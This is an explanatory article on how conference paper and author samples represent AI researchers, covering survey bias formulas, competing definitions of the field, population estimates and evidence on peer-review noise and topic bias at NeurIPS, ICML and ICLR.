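# How Well Conference Papers and Their Authors Represent AI Researchers

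## What conference samples are and how they can mislead

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers publish much of their best-known work at a few large annual conferences. The three main ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Some studies add AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly.

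Claims about what "AI researchers" do or believe are often based on these conferences. Analysts count the accepted papers or survey the people who wrote them. Both methods use a list made for running a conference to represent the whole field.

### How conference publication works

In machine learning, a conference paper counts as a full publication, whereas in biology or economics a conference talk is usually a preview of work that will be formally published in a journal. AAAI, for example, treats journals and other archival conferences alike, refusing any paper that either has already published or is still reviewing.

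The usual explanation for why AI researchers submit to conferences is speed. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September, twenty weeks later, while journals rarely commit to a date. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe conferences as an efficient way to exchange peer-reviewed work and as the place where researchers win recognition and find collaborators. They argue that the yearly cycle has become too slow because a line of AI research often runs its course in under seven months, so some results are out of date before their authors present them. If they are right, researchers must also have other reasons to keep submitting, and the prestige of acceptance is probably an important one.

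Machine learning also has journals, which take papers all year round. NeurIPS (2026) invited presentations of 88 journal papers at its 2026 meeting, compared with nearly 8,000 papers in the main programme. Of the 88, 64 came from one journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

Each conference selects papers in much the same way. Authors upload an anonymous manuscript by the deadline. The organisers "desk-reject" submissions that break the rules, turning them down without a full review. Other researchers review the rest, and the authors respond to the reviews. An area chair, an experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then recommends acceptance or rejection, and more senior chairs settle the final list.

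Area chairs can sway decisions against the reviewers' scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says that the conference often accepted papers because their area chairs argued for them against the reviewers, and rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious flaw late in the process. The organisers concede that rapid growth has made the whole process noisier.

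Acceptance rates depend on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) reported a rate of 27.4% for its 2026 meeting, which is 5,355 accepted papers out of 19,525 submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 of those submissions, and the organisers desk-rejected 779. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, about 39% were accepted.

### How large the conferences have become

*NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), an analysis for the cloud computing company Nebius, reports that the first NeurIPS drew about 600 scientists to Denver in 1987 and produced 90 papers. It lists about 35,000 attendees and 7,896 main-track papers for the 2026 meeting, which is spread over Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. ICML accepted 270 papers in 2015 and more than 6,500 in 2026.

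| Conference | Submitted 2025 | Accepted 2025 | Submitted 2026 | Accepted 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,603 | 3,704 | 19,525 | 5,357 |
| ICML | 12,107 | 3,260 | 24,661 | 6,552 |
| NeurIPS (main track) | 21,575 | 5,290 | – | 7,896 |

The ICLR row comes from the final fact sheet of ICLR (2026), which lists two more accepted papers than the organisers' earlier retrospective. The ICML figures are from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* for 2025 and ICML (2026) for 2026. The NeurIPS figures are from NeurIPS (2025) for 2025 and Sokolov and Kogan for 2026. Sokolov and Kogan's ICML count is 200 papers below the official one, so their NeurIPS figure may also be slightly off. Together, the three conferences accepted about 12,250 papers in 2025 and about 19,800 in 2026, a rise of roughly 60%. AAAI is on a similar scale. Writing for AAAI, the organisers of its 2026 meeting recalled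 that they were worried when the number of abstracts passed 30,000.

The number of papers can rise because researchers publish more each, as well as because there are more researchers. Chen and colleagues estimate that university faculty in AI now publish over 4.5 papers each per year, more than twice the rate of a decade ago. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the meeting's chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many submissions with small variations on one theme, a problem that generative AI tools make worse. Organisers have started to limit submissions. AAAI set a limit of 10 per author for 2026, and ICLR allows 20 per author for 2027 but only one from "new authors". Such rules can change who appears on a conference's author list without any change in the field itself.

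### Papers as a picture of the work, authors as a picture of opinion

People use conference samples for two different purposes, and a sample can serve one and fail the other.

One use of conference samples is to describe what the field works on. Sokolov and Kogan searched the abstracts of 19,152 papers from the three 2026 conferences, leaving out benchmark papers. Between ICLR in April and NeurIPS in December, the share of abstracts that mention coding agents more than doubled, as did the share that mention GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on graphics chips. The share that mention chain-of-thought, a technique in which a model writes out its reasoning, fell by about 40%.

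These differences may partly reflect a field changing direction within eight months, but the comparison is between different conferences, which attract different work. NeurIPS was the last of the three that year, yet it had the smallest share of papers on AI agents, at 3.4%. Some of the counts are also very small, such as GPU-kernel papers, which went from 6 to 22. And papers presented in December were due in May, so even a perfect count would describe the field as it stood in the spring.

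The other purpose is to find out what researchers think. This requires turning a list of papers into a list of people, which changes the make-up of the sample. Chen and colleagues started with 4,037 first authors at NeurIPS 2024 and had 3,836 after removing duplicates. Team size has a larger effect. Sokolov and Kogan found that 7% of NeurIPS papers had ten or more authors, compared with 21% of the papers on agents. A survey that invites every author would therefore probably reach a larger share of agent researchers than the 3.4% of papers on agents suggests. Inviting only first authors would mostly correct this, but it would also leave out many senior researchers, whose names tend to come last.

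Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, provide a good example of an author survey. In autumn 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 responded. They chose these venues to match a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Grace's team had picked NeurIPS and ICML because they were the two largest conferences that were widely cited and general in subject. Conferences are also practical to sample from because they publish the name of every author, and there is no register of AI researchers.

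Reusing the same venues also lets researchers compare answers over time. The share of respondents who thought that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did was 49% in 2016 and 68% in Zhang's 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues warn that they had changed the definition of AI safety between the surveys, which could explain part of the gap. The venues also change. ICML had 270 papers in 2015 and has 6,552 today, and there is no reason to assume that its authors then and now are alike.

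### Coverage error and non-response bias

In survey research, the **target population** is the whole group that a claim is about, such as everyone who does AI research, though people disagree about who belongs in that group. The **sampling frame** is the list from which a study draws its people or papers. For most of Zhang's sample, the frame was researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018.

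**Coverage error** occurs when the frame does not match the target population. The usual worry is that the frame leaves people out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their frame underrepresented industry researchers who build products, because these researchers publish less at conferences. A frame can also include people outside the target population, such as a psychologist who helped with one paper and does no other AI research.

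For people left out, the size of the error follows from simple arithmetic:

Coverage bias = share missed × (figure among covered people − figure among missed people)

or, in symbols, B = w × (C − M), where w is the share of the target population that the frame misses, C is the average or percentage among the people it covers, and M is the same figure among those it misses. The formula works because the true figure is a blend of the two groups, (1 − w) × C + w × M. Subtract that from C, which is what a perfect survey of the frame would report, and w × (C − M) remains.

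Suppose a frame misses 30% of a field, and 40% of the people it covers hold some view, compared with 20% of the people it misses. The true figure is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%, but a survey that reached everyone in the frame would report 40%. The 6-point error is the share of the field missed times the difference between the two groups, 0.3 × (40 − 20), so it doesn't depend on the number of respondents. Inviting more people from the same list makes the result more precise, but it will still center on 40%.

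**Non-response bias** arises at the next step, when people who answer differ from people who were invited and did not. It has the same form:

Non-response bias = share not answering × (figure among respondents − figure among non-respondents)

or B = v × (R − N), where v is the share of invited people who do not answer, and R and N are the figures for the two groups.

In Zhang's survey, 17% of the people invited responded, so v, the share who did not, was 0.83. Among respondents, 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority. If 68% of non-respondents agreed, the low response rate caused no bias. If 58% did, the bias was 0.83 × 10, or about 8 points, and the true figure for everyone invited was about 60%. In principle, the true figure could have been anywhere from 12%, if no non-respondents agreed, to 94%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is at all plausible, but we can rule them out only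 by judging what non-respondents probably thought, because the survey contains none of their answers.

A low response rate is therefore a warning sign, but it does not show how biased a sample is. It increases the effect of any difference between the people who answered and those who did not. Using public information, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. It is much harder to find out whether the two groups also differed in their opinions.

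Coverage bias and non-response bias can add up or partly cancel out. In the earlier example, 40% of people in the frame hold the view, 6 points above the true 34% because of coverage. Suppose only a fifth of them answer. If 48% of respondents and 38% of non-respondents hold the view, non-response adds another 8 points, so the survey result is 14 points too high. If the figures are instead 32% and 42%, non-response lowers the result by 8 points, and the survey happens to be only 2 points too low.

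### What weighting can repair

The standard remedy is **weighting**, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known shares of the population. If 80 of 100 respondents work at universities and 20 at companies, but the field is 60% academic and 40% industrial, each academic counts as 0.75 of a person (60 ÷ 80) and each industry researcher as 2 (40 ÷ 20). A view held by half of the academics and 30% of the industry researchers in this sample would have 46% support before weighting and 42% after.

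Weighting works only to the extent that the industry researchers who answered resemble those who did not. If the 20 respondents from companies all work in research labs that encourage publishing, doubling their weight doubles the influence of those labs and adds no information about product teams. Weighting also cannot represent a group with no respondents. Finally, it requires knowing each group's true share of the population, which depends on who counts as an AI researcher.

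### Representative for which question?

Whether a sample is representative depends on the question, because the second term in both formulas changes with it. In the earlier example, the frame misses 30% of a field. If covered and missed people are equally likely to hold a view, the bias on that view is zero. If the question is whether someone has published at a major conference, every covered person has and no missed person has, so the frame shows 100% when the true figure is 70%.

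Academics were more likely to respond to Zhang and colleagues' survey, so it would be a poor guide to how many conference authors work in universities. This imbalance matters less for the survey's questions about which parts of their research scientists should share. Among respondents, 84% thought that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, and only 22% thought so about the trained model. Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between academic and industry respondents, and when two groups answer alike, having too many of one barely changes the total. However, each respondent rated only three of the seven items, so a modest gap between the sectors would be easy to miss. The comparison also included only industry researchers who publish at conferences and answer surveys.

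## Who belongs to the AI research community

Every study of AI researchers has to build its own list of them, and the criteria it uses in effect define the field. Some studies include only people with a recent paper at one of a few conferences. Others include everyone with a job building AI, or everyone in a related occupation. The counts range from about 20,000 people worldwide to nearly 28 million in the United States alone.

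### Four definitions and their sizes

The narrowest widely used definition counts only conference authors. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used it for the 2023 edition of ESPAI. They collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The definition varies between surveys. The 2022 edition drew only on NeurIPS and ICML, and 42% of the 2023 respondents had published at neither.

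There are probably far more conference authors today, since the three main conferences accepted about 19,800 papers in 2026. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied computer science papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post preprints (papers shared without waiting for peer review). Between 2023 and 2025, the average paper had 4.75 authors and the average author appeared on 2.36 papers a year. At those rates, 19,800 papers would have about 40,000 different authors. The true number is probably higher, because the average author is unlikely to have 2.36 papers a year at just three conferences.

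This definition excludes everyone whose papers the conferences rejected. AAAI received submissions from over 75,000 people for its 2026 meeting alone, more than three times the number of names on the ESPAI list.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey run from University College London, uses a wider definition that includes anyone who has written an AI preprint. The team found 165,226 authors on 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four arXiv categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language). They chose arXiv because it is popular with researchers outside universities. Their list also includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

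The figure of 165,226 is probably too low, even for those four categories. Data from Li and colleagues imply that arXiv received about 77,500 computer science papers in 2021. At that rate, 43,325 papers would be only 14% of a four-year total. Yet machine learning and computer vision account for nearly two-fifths of the growth in arXiv's computer science papers since 2010–2012, so the London list probably draws on only some of the relevant papers. An upper limit for 2025 is 308,583, the number of people who posted any computer science paper that year.

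The third definition covers anyone with an AI publication in a bibliographic database, including journal articles and papers from smaller conferences. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, or 41% of all computer science publications in its database, OpenAlex. About 124,000 appeared in journals and 62,000 at conferences of every kind. The 12,250 papers that the three main conferences accepted in 2025 equal less than 5% of the 2024 total.

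These totals depend on how analysts decide whether a paper is about AI. Stanford HAI used software that classifies English-language papers by their titles and abstracts. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses a stricter rule, counting a paper on computer vision or language processing only if the database also tags it as "AI" or "machine learning". *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) counts everything published in 41 conferences and 146 journals, instead of selecting papers by topic.

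Turning publications into people takes another step. Li and colleagues divide each paper equally among its authors, so that

number of papers = number of authors × average output per author

By this measure, arXiv computer science authors average about 0.5 papers a year. If the same rate held for all AI publications, 258,000 papers would imply about 516,000 authors in 2024. Journal authors may publish at a different rate, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

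Stanford HAI also reports a direct count from Zeki, a data company that identifies AI "authors and inventors" from research papers, datasets and models. Zeki's 2025 figures add up to about 523,000 people in 21 countries, including 220,520 in the United States. That total is close to 516,000 mostly by luck, because Zeki leaves out China, the largest single source of AI publications. The count evidently measures something broader than authorship, since it includes more than four times as many people in the United States as in India, although India produced slightly more AI publications in 2024.

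The broadest definition of the AI research community includes everyone with the job or the training to do AI research, whether or not they publish. No one has a good worldwide count. The closest current figure is for the United States. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that 519,000 people there worked in AI development in March 2026.

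To get this figure, they trained a classifier to recognise job advertisements for people who build AI systems. They then multiplied the share of matching advertisements in each occupation by the number of people employed in it. The method assumes that current jobs resemble advertised ones. It counts development as well as research, so it includes engineers who deploy existing models.

If the United States had 42% of the AI developers in the 21 countries, matching its share of Zeki's authors and inventors, the total would be about 1.2 million. This figure is very rough, and small changes in wording can change such estimates greatly. CSET's earlier definition, based on occupation alone, gives nearly 28 million AI workers in the United States, 54 times the number of US developers used in this estimate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes people with the right skills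 who "could actively develop and maintain AI systems", even if they currently do other work.

Finding the researchers within this workforce is harder still. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used CVs to look for them at 403 consultancies that offer machine learning services. They estimate that about 1,121 of the 3.27 million employees have the skills for machine learning research, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. Their method wrongly flags about 7% of people without those skills. That error rate would produce about 240,000 false positives across these firms, so the estimate depends heavily on statistical corrections. When they tried the method on Anthropic, a frontier AI company with 2,000 employees at the time, it found only 9 researchers. They call this result implausible and attribute it to settings tuned for consultancies.

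| Definition | People | Period and place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | about 21,800 | 2022, worldwide | Grace and colleagues |
| Authors of AI preprints | 165,226 | January 2020 to February 2024, worldwide | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Authors of any AI publication | about 516,000 | 2024, worldwide | rough estimate from Stanford HAI and Li and colleagues |
| AI workforce | 519,000 | March 2026, United States only | Rathinam and Kinoshita |

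### How much of each population a conference sample covers

A **coverage ratio** is the share of a target population that a sampling frame reaches:

Coverage ratio = people in both the frame and the population ÷ people in the population

It equals 1 − w, where w is the share missed in the formula for coverage bias.

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of their 21,800 names, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The coverage ratio is 85% (18,459 ÷ 21,800) if the target population is authors at the six venues, at most 11% (18,459 ÷ 165,226) if it is authors of AI preprints, and at most 3.6% (18,459 ÷ 516,000) if it is authors of any AI publication. Given these population counts, the last two figures are maximums because they assume that every conference author also belongs to the larger group.

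Incomplete coverage can have a large effect on a survey result. Suppose the people a survey can reach are 10 points more likely to hold some view than the people it can't. The coverage bias is then 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points for authors at the six venues, 0.89 × 10 = 8.9 points for preprint authors, and about 9.6 points for people with any AI publication. Once a frame misses most of a population, missing more of it adds little bias, and the size of the bias depends almost entirely on how much the people it covers disagree with the people it misses.

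These ratios also mix different periods. The ESPAI list covers one year of papers, while the preprint list covers more than four. A longer period takes in more people, including many who have since stopped publishing. If half of the 165,226 preprint authors posted something in 2022, the matching population for that year would be about 82,600, and the maximum coverage ratio would double to 22%. A complete list of preprint authors, however, would be longer and would lower the ratio.

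Comparing two single years can also mislead. Li and colleagues counted 155,620 arXiv computer science authors in 2021 and 308,583 in 2025. Only 68,081 people published in both years, so a complete list of the 2021 authors would cover 22% of the 2025 population, even though the 2021 total is about half the 2025 total. Pooling the two years gives a population of 396,122, well above the number active in either.

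This turnover also affects how long a survey stays useful. About two-thirds of the 2025 authors posted their first arXiv computer science paper after 2021. Not all of them were new to research, however, as roughly three-quarters of the people who first posted there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere.

### Hard cases

People at the edge of the field show where the definitions disagree.

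| Person | Conference authors | Preprint authors | Authors of any AI publication | AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company engineer who has never published | No | No | No | Yes |
| Student with one workshop paper | Usually not | If it is on arXiv | If a database lists it | Depends on the student's work |
| Biologist who applies a standard model | Rarely | If the paper is in an AI category | Depends on the classifier | Usually not |
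| Philosopher of AI | Rarely | If the paper is in an AI category | Depends on the classifier | Usually not |
| Professor who left research | Until the window closes | Until the window closes | Until the window closes | Only if past training counts |
| Conference attendee who does not publish | No | No | No | Depends on the job |

Engineers at frontier companies are the most serious omission from the first three definitions. They may spend every day improving the most capable models without appearing in any list of papers. Rathinam and Kinoshita would include them, because their rule counts any job that clearly contributes directly to building AI systems. A job that might contribute directly counts only if it requires technical AI skills. The rule also includes project managers who directly support technical development, though few people would call them researchers.

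Whether the student belongs to the community depends on how much a workshop paper counts. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and NeurIPS had 63 of them in 2025. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* leaves out workshop papers because workshops usually accept a larger share of submissions. On arXiv, though, the student's paper counts the same as any other.

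Many such students won't stay. Li and colleagues followed people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022. Their figures imply that about 71% of those who started with an established co-author published again within three years, compared with about 52% of those whose co-authors were all newcomers. Counting every first-time author therefore includes many people who will soon leave, but excluding them all would miss some who will make up the field a few years later.

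The biologist's case matters because scientists who use AI are a fast-growing group. According to the United Nations University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025 and now make up 5.8–8.8% of research output. If the biologist uses an off-the-shelf image classifier to count cells and files the paper under machine learning on arXiv, O'Donovan and colleagues would include the biologist in their population. If the paper appears only in a biology journal, it probably falls outside Stanford HAI's total, which covers computer science. Rathinam and Kinoshita would exclude the biologist for using AI rather than building it.

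That seems right for a question about how soon AI will be able to write its own training code, since using a standard model gives little insight into how models improve. But the biologist may be better able than a specialist in training methods to judge whether AI speeds up science.

Philosophers of AI present a similar problem. They have probably thought harder than most conference authors about whether a machine could be conscious, but few survey users would count their forecasts of chip efficiency as expert opinion. The preprint definition includes philosophers who post in an AI category, while workforce definitions mostly exclude them. Neither definition depends on which questions a person knows about.

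Whether a survey includes the professor who left research depends on its time window. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in 2022, so a professor who retired in between still counted. In June 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited people with papers from as far back as January 2020, so someone could have left research more than four years earlier. The professor still knows the field's history but may not have worked with current models, which matters more for forecasts than for views on research ethics.

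Finally, conferences draw many people who do not publish at them. Stanford HAI counted 26,380 attendees at NeurIPS in 2025, in person and online, when the conference accepted 5,290 papers. The attendees included authors but may also have included engineers, recruiters, journalists and students, so attendance alone is weak evidence that someone does research. It is also a poor basis for estimating the size of the field, because the combined total of 101,120 for 16 conferences counts a person who goes to three of them three times.

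### The case for a narrow or a wide definition

Supporters of the narrow definition argue that conference authors are the people who advance the methods. These authors have watched the technology develop up close, and reviewers have judged their work to be new and sound. Grace and colleagues argue more modestly that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting but are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology. On this view, adding hundreds of thousands of people who only apply existing methods would make a survey larger but not better informed.

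Critics can object that authorship is a poor test of who advances the methods, because it includes a psychologist who helped with one paper and excludes an engineer who trains frontier models but does not publish. Defenders can answer that any simple rule misclassifies some borderline cases, and that a public list of authors at least lets others check and repeat the survey. That is a good reason to use conference authors as a sampling frame, but not to treat them as the whole field.

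The case for the wide definition starts from the claims people make about AI researchers. Grace and colleagues refer to "AI authors" in their title, but they also conclude that concern about existential risk from AI is "widely held within the AI research community". That community includes many people who had no paper at the six venues in 2022. A survey that could not have reached most AI researchers needs further argument to support a claim about AI researchers in general.

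One objection to a wide definition is that it soon includes people with no special knowledge of AI research. CSET's earlier count of 28 million workers is an extreme example, and Rathinam and Kinoshita narrowed it because it mixed people who build AI with people who merely use it or whose jobs it might change. But a moderately wide definition can avoid this problem. Among the preprint authors who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 75% said their job mostly involves AI, and another 20% said it somewhat does. People with only a slight connection to AI may have ignored the survey, so the full list could include a larger share of them.

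A harder objection to the wide definition is that nobody can list everyone it covers, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. Researchers who never publish fit the definition but appear in none of the available sampling frames, so a survey that claims to use it may still reach only authors. Stating the wider target is still useful because it shows how much of the population is missing and where other evidence is needed.

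Much of the disagreement comes from using one survey both to make forecasts and to measure opinion among AI researchers. Forecasters don't need to be representative if they predict well, and a small group with the right knowledge could do better than a perfect cross-section of the field. A claim such as "half of AI researchers believe this" does require a representative sample, and expertise cannot make up for a missing group. A survey of conference authors can therefore be a reasonable source of forecasts but weak evidence of how common a view is among AI researchers.

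## How publication selects papers and authors

To appear in a conference sample, a researcher needs an employer that permits publication, a finished paper, a reason to submit it to a major conference, and reviewers who recommend it. If a study samples papers instead of inviting every author, it must also select one of the researcher's papers. Most of these steps exclude some kinds of researchers more than others.

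### Authors with many papers

Drawing a sample of papers is the easiest step to analyse because its effect can be calculated. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, for example, describes how MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied where leading AI researchers come from and where they work. Its team drew 186 papers at random from NeurIPS 2022 and looked up the education and employers of their 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages.

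MacroPolo gives the number of accepted papers as both 2,761 and 2,671. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because it is 25.7% of the 10,411 submissions, which matches the acceptance rate that MacroPolo reports. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2022 Venue Overview* also has the same count. The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2022) lists 2,905 accepted papers, but subtracting the 163 dataset papers and 69 journal papers leaves 2,673. MacroPolo therefore sampled 186 of 2,671 papers, or 7%.

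Call this sampling rate f. The draw misses any one paper with probability 1 − f, so it misses all k of an author's papers with probability (1 − f)^k. The author gets into the sample unless that happens:

Chance of inclusion = 1 − (1 − f)^k

At a 7% sampling rate, an author of one paper has a 7% chance of inclusion, an author of three has a 20% chance, and an author of ten has a 52% chance. These figures assume that the draws are independent, which is not quite true because the same paper cannot be drawn twice, but with 2,671 papers the difference is negligible.

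Suppose a conference has 900 authors with one paper each and 100 authors with ten each. A 7% sample of papers would include about 63 of the first group and 52 of the second. The prolific authors would make up 45% of the sampled authors but only 10% of all authors at the conference. They would be even more overrepresented if the study counted people once per appearance, because someone with ten papers would appear ten times as often, on average, as someone with one.

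Few authors at real conferences have ten papers, so the distortion in MacroPolo's data is probably much smaller. The data still overrepresents people who put their names on many papers, such as professors with large research groups. MacroPolo calls its sample representative, which is fair for papers but not for authors.

Weighting each author by one divided by their chance of inclusion would correct this. Someone with one paper would count as 14.3 people (1 ÷ 0.07) and someone with ten as 1.9 (1 ÷ 0.52). MacroPolo's methodology does not mention such weights. Without them, even comparisons over time are slightly unreliable. MacroPolo's earlier sample took 175 of the 1,428 papers at NeurIPS 2019 (12%), so someone with ten papers was about six times as likely to appear as someone with one, compared with over seven times in 2022.

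Surveys such as ESPAI avoid this problem by inviting each author once, regardless of how many papers they have. But the same formula applies earlier, when researchers submit their work. If f is the acceptance rate and k is the number of papers a person submits, it gives the chance that at least one is accepted, which puts the person on the author list.

| Papers | Chance of inclusion in a 7% sample of accepted papers | Chance of at least one acceptance at a 25% rate |
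|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 25% |
| 2 | 14% | 44% |
| 3 | 20% | 58% |
| 5 | 30% | 76% |
| 10 | 52% | 94% |

The last column assumes that every paper has the same chance of acceptance and that the decisions are independent. In practice, some authors are better than others, so decisions on the same author's papers are correlated. A complete list of conference authors still over-represents people who submit many papers.

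### How much of peer review is luck

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two committees, which judged those papers independently.

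In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, which received 9,122 submissions. They duplicated 10% of the papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair. The committees did not know that a second copy existed, but the submitting authors did and answered each set of reviews separately.

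| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |

Cortes and Lawrence report the 2014 disagreement rate as 25.0%, but 43 out of 166 is 25.9%. The 2021 rate is slightly too low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. Excluding those papers raises the rate to 26.6%.

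The two committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Rerunning the conference would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers, but not necessarily half of the authors, because some had other papers.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were the best. In 2021, six of the duplicated papers earned an oral presentation, the highest category, from one committee, but each was offered only a poster by the other. MacroPolo also studied all 955 authors on the 190 oral papers at NeurIPS 2022 as a proxy for the "most elite" researchers. It says this part has no margin of error because it includes every oral paper. There is no sampling error, but another set of reviewers might have chosen a very different group.

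Some rejected papers later become famous. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) gives several examples in its appendix on fallible reviewing. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected the paper on knowledge distillation, a standard way of training a small model to imitate a large one. ICLR rejected the paper on Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, then reversed the decision.

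Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation among 414 accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among papers NeurIPS rejected that later appeared elsewhere. Reviewers could recognise weak papers, but their scores were little help in predicting which accepted papers would be influential. This weakens the argument that conference authors are the people who advance the field, because acceptance shows only that a paper met a fairly low standard and then had some luck.

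No major conference has run a similar experiment since 2021, but two recent studies use public review scores to estimate the noise in decisions. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) modelled ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over that period. Huang's model predicted 21.9% disagreement in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, but the actual rate among papers that reached a decision was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates may be somewhat low.

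*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, using the scores that reviewers gave before any discussion. In its simulations, new reviewers would again accept 56% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2023, compared with 47% for ICLR 2027. A paper in the top tenth by quality had a 13% risk of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Huang used final scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in the noise of final scores up to 2025. Reviewers' initial scores are what have become less informative. Scores then converge during discussion, mostly because reviewers who gave low scores raise them, but this agreement does not necessarily improve decisions. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the score changes without new information about the papers, selection became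 slightly worse. Real discussions can also correct mistakes, which their simulation could not capture.

### Random rejection and shared taste

Random rejection does limited harm to a survey of authors. If every submission has the same chance of acceptance regardless of its topic or its author's opinions, the accepted papers are a random sample of the submissions. The smaller sample makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

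Taste is different because it pushes in the same direction every time. The effect on a group of papers follows from a simple formula:

Group's share of accepted papers = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the group's share of submissions, a is its acceptance rate and b is the acceptance rate for all other papers. If a and b are equal, the group's share of accepted papers is also p. If a is higher than b, the group is overrepresented among accepted papers, and a larger conference with the same acceptance rates would overrepresent it just as much.

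The two NeurIPS experiments could measure only noise. If both committees disliked a topic, they would both reject papers on it, and the experiment would count that as agreement. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point with an imaginary conference that accepts papers based on how many references they have, so its committees would be perfectly consistent but wrong. They add that some variation may be useful because it can stop reviewers from completely shutting out one type of paper. The simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues can't detect shared prejudice either, because they define quality as whatever a paper's reviewers have in common.

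Noisy reviewing can also skew which authors are selected, because it favors people who submit many papers. A person with one excellent paper would always get in if reviewing were perfectly reliable, but with noisy reviewing that paper might be rejected while a colleague with ten decent papers almost certainly gets one accepted. Authors can resubmit, and three attempts at a 25% acceptance rate give a 58% chance of success. But resubmitting takes time and persistence, and a survey that uses one year of papers may still miss these authors.

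Acceptance rates differ between topics. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics. Among the 146 topics large enough to compare, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images. At these rates, if a conference received only papers on these two topics, in equal numbers, 72% of the accepted papers would be about radiance fields.

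With 146 topics, part of that range is due to chance, but 19 topics still differed from the average after the strictest statistical correction. Medical-imaging papers did worse than average and robot-manipulation papers did better. Such differences are another reason conference samples may contain few scientists who apply AI to other fields.

Acceptance rates could differ between topics because some topics attract better work, so Xu and colleagues compared papers with almost identical scores. Among papers that scored about 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6%, and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. These are extremes too, and in 2026 alone the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points.

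Even this comparison does not prove unfairness, since reviewers in one area may score more harshly than those in another, and area chairs may rightly adjust for that. But the preference affects representativeness whether or not it is fair. If radiance-field papers really are better, their authors still make up a larger share of the accepted list than of the field.

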